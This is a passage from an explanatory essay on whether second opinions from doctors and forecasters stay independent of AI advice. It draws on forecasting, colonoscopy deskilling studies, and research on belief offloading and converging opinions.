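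Some of that correlation comes from chance in the outcomes rather than from shared mistakes. If three forecasters each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads and it lands tails, their errors are identical even though none of them made a mistake. Any group of sensible forecasters will share errors of this kind, and the study does not report a correlation between human forecasters for comparison. The figure still shows that averaging the three models' forecasts would improve accuracy only a little.

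The test for spread used Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The study compared the community's forecasts on 179 questions before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The forecasts tended to move towards the models' predictions, but their movement towards the right answer explained this shift. Any remaining influence of the models was too small to distinguish from zero.

This is weak evidence that people had not picked up the errors, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The models' forecasts date from 2025, so nobody could have consulted those models in 2022. Metaculus users are also unusually practised forecasters, and their collective forecasts had about half the average squared error of the best model's (0.084 against 0.161), so they had little reason to defer to it.

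The study also compared people's and models' errors by question category. Before ChatGPT's launch, people tended to overestimate the chances of events in the same categories as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, for example, people and models both overestimated by 0.25 on average. After the launch the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what one would expect if people had been copying the models. But there were only five categories, and one, health, had only six questions after the launch, so both correlations could be largely chance.

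If the earlier resemblance is real, the models most likely learned people's biases from their writing. A chatbot could then make the same mistake as the patient even if she had never used one before. Suppose she thinks stopping must be safe because she feels well, and many people online have written the same. If the chatbot agrees, its answer may seem like independent support for her hunch when it partly repeats a common error.

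### Advisers who consult the same AI

When a patient asks her doctor about a chatbot's advice, the doctor may consult the same chatbot before he answers, so his opinion will partly copy the advice she wants to check. Using the chatbot can make him a better doctor, but it can also make him less useful as a check on it.

Suppose an AI answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and doctors judging alone each answer 800 correctly. The doctors' errors are independent of the AI's and of one another's. Now suppose each doctor adopts the AI's answer half the time and otherwise judges alone.

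| | Doctors judge alone | Doctors adopt the AI's answer half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor is right | 80% | 85% |
| A majority of three doctors is right | 90% | 91% |
| A majority of 15 doctors is right | 99.6% | 92% |
| AI errors that one doctor exposes (of 100) | 80 | 40 |

Using the AI makes each doctor five percentage points more accurate, but each then exposes only half as many of the AI's errors. Three doctors who vote do slightly better if they use the AI, but 15 do much worse, because 15 independent doctors could have corrected almost every individual mistake by voting. A patient who sees only one doctor therefore benefits if the doctor uses the AI well, unless the patient came to check that same AI's advice.

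*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a preregistered study in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when it was instructed to be overconfident. This result fits the first row of the table, but we can't tell from a gain in individual accuracy whether the forecasters also became more alike. The survey also covers research in which giving advisers different evidence prevented them from simply following one another. A clinic could apply this by having one doctor examine the patient and another review her records before either consults the AI.

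There is also evidence that people add something when they answer separately. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that Abels and Lenaerts (2025) tested groups of two to 16 members and found that mixed groups of people and language models did better than groups of only people or only models. The models were individually more accurate, while the people were more varied. The mixed groups' advantage would presumably shrink if the people looked at the models' answers first.

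The patient may not realise how much of her doctor's advice came from the AI, and even if she does, she may still give him the credit. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to plan a term's courses with an adviser in a simulation. In some versions the adviser missed an invalid course, and in some an AI assistant visibly helped to correct the mistake. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

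Mistakes lowered people's trust in the adviser, but seeing the AI correct them did not raise trust in the AI. The researchers conclude that people continue to hold the human adviser responsible. They did not test whether people count an adviser and his AI as two sources, but people could easily make that mistake if the advice seems to be his own. That gives the patient another reason to ask her doctor whether he has consulted an AI.

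### Can constant use weaken the skill to check?

Even when a doctor puts the AI aside to judge a case alone, he may do it less well if he normally has its help. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which Zhou (2025) summarises and assesses in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

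Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 but still performed some colonoscopies without it. Researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a difference of 60 patients per 1,000 examinations.

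The drop is unlikely to be pure chance, but the AI may not have caused it. Venet Osmani, a clinical AI researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. The study did not report how long they spent looking, and it is unclear whether the centres assigned all the later unassisted patients at random. However, more of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not detectably change, and the doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight afterwards.

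A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
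|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. Some of that gain seems to remain in the last column, but this remainder disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did very few examinations in the last phase. Three of the experienced doctors improved between the first and last phases, and three got worse.

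Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill in Poland may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI much, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The trial was also too small to rule out a drop of about five percentage points among these experienced doctors.

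The Polish measurement is more relevant to second opinions, because a doctor whom a patient asks to judge without AI will probably have used it earlier that day. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such deskilling only in the Polish study. AI may also still help patients on balance. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it.

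Suppose, in the earlier example, that constant use of AI lowered a doctor's unassisted accuracy from 80% to 75%. He would still catch 75 of the AI's 100 errors, down from 80, but he would wrongly challenge 225 of its 900 right answers, up from 180. A doctor who kept his skill but adopted the AI's answer half the time would catch only 40 errors. If these figures are anywhere near realistic, forming his own opinion first matters more than avoiding AI the rest of the time.

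None of this measures how constant use affects laypeople. Zhou mentions a preprint in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than people who wrote without it, but lower activity during a task is not a loss of ability. The patient never had a pharmacologist's skills, so she can't lose them. But she might stop doing things she can do, such as noting her symptoms or reading the leaflet, which could alert her to a mistake.

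### Belief offloading and converging opinions

People have long used notebooks and phones to avoid having to remember things. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) argues that people can hand over forming beliefs to AI in a similar way. The paper defines belief offloading as happening when an AI's output helps cause a person to adopt a belief, the person reasons or acts on it, and the belief continues to guide them after the conversation.

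In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an expensive supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to identify with a "posh" group, although their existing beliefs might have led them to choose the cheaper ALDI. The authors expect such a belief to affect related beliefs. Because millions of people use the same few models, they expect an update to one model could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction.

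The paper is conceptual and does not show how often any of this happens. Its definition also covers much ordinary learning. Someone who believes her doctor that smoking causes cancer, quits and never changes her mind would meet all three conditions, with the doctor in place of the AI. Guingrich and colleagues try to separate the cases by saying that an AI generates or frames a belief while a human witness passes one on, but doctors also frame and combine evidence. The definition applies whether or not the belief is true or the AI deserved trust, so belief offloading is not the same as over-reliance.

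The third condition is still worth testing because it limits what a central correction can do. If the chatbot wrongly tells the patient that people can safely stop most medicines within two weeks, she may apply that belief to her next prescription without asking again. She would then miss the correction even if the developer fixed the answer the next day.

Evidence that people's opinions are converging is harder to find than evidence that AI output is uniform. Interia Geekweek's *1,2 mld osób korzysta z ChatGPT tygodniowo* describes a University of Copenhagen study that collected about 70 million statements from 27 language models on 155 topics. GPT-5 gave the most varied answers, yet the information in them was at least 18.7% less diverse than Google's search results. People who use search engines may not read more widely, though, since they may open only the first result. The researchers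 also predict that the range of information could keep shrinking if developers train new models on the output of old ones.

In an experiment on writing, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that when people could use story ideas from a language model, readers rated their stories as more creative, but the stories were more alike. Each writer had a reason to use the tool, even though the group lost variety. The table of doctors shows the same pattern, with accuracy in place of creativity. The finding about stories may not extend to beliefs, because someone can borrow a plot without changing her mind about anything.

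To show that shared AI advice makes opinions converge, researchers would need to compare people who use it for months with similar people who do not. They would also need to measure accuracy, because opinions can converge when more people learn the truth, as seems to have happened with the Metaculus forecasts. If a chatbot rightly persuades a million people not to stop a medicine suddenly, their opinions will converge and they will be safer. People will be worse off only if the advice is wrong, or if so few of them still form their own view that nobody notices when it becomes wrong.
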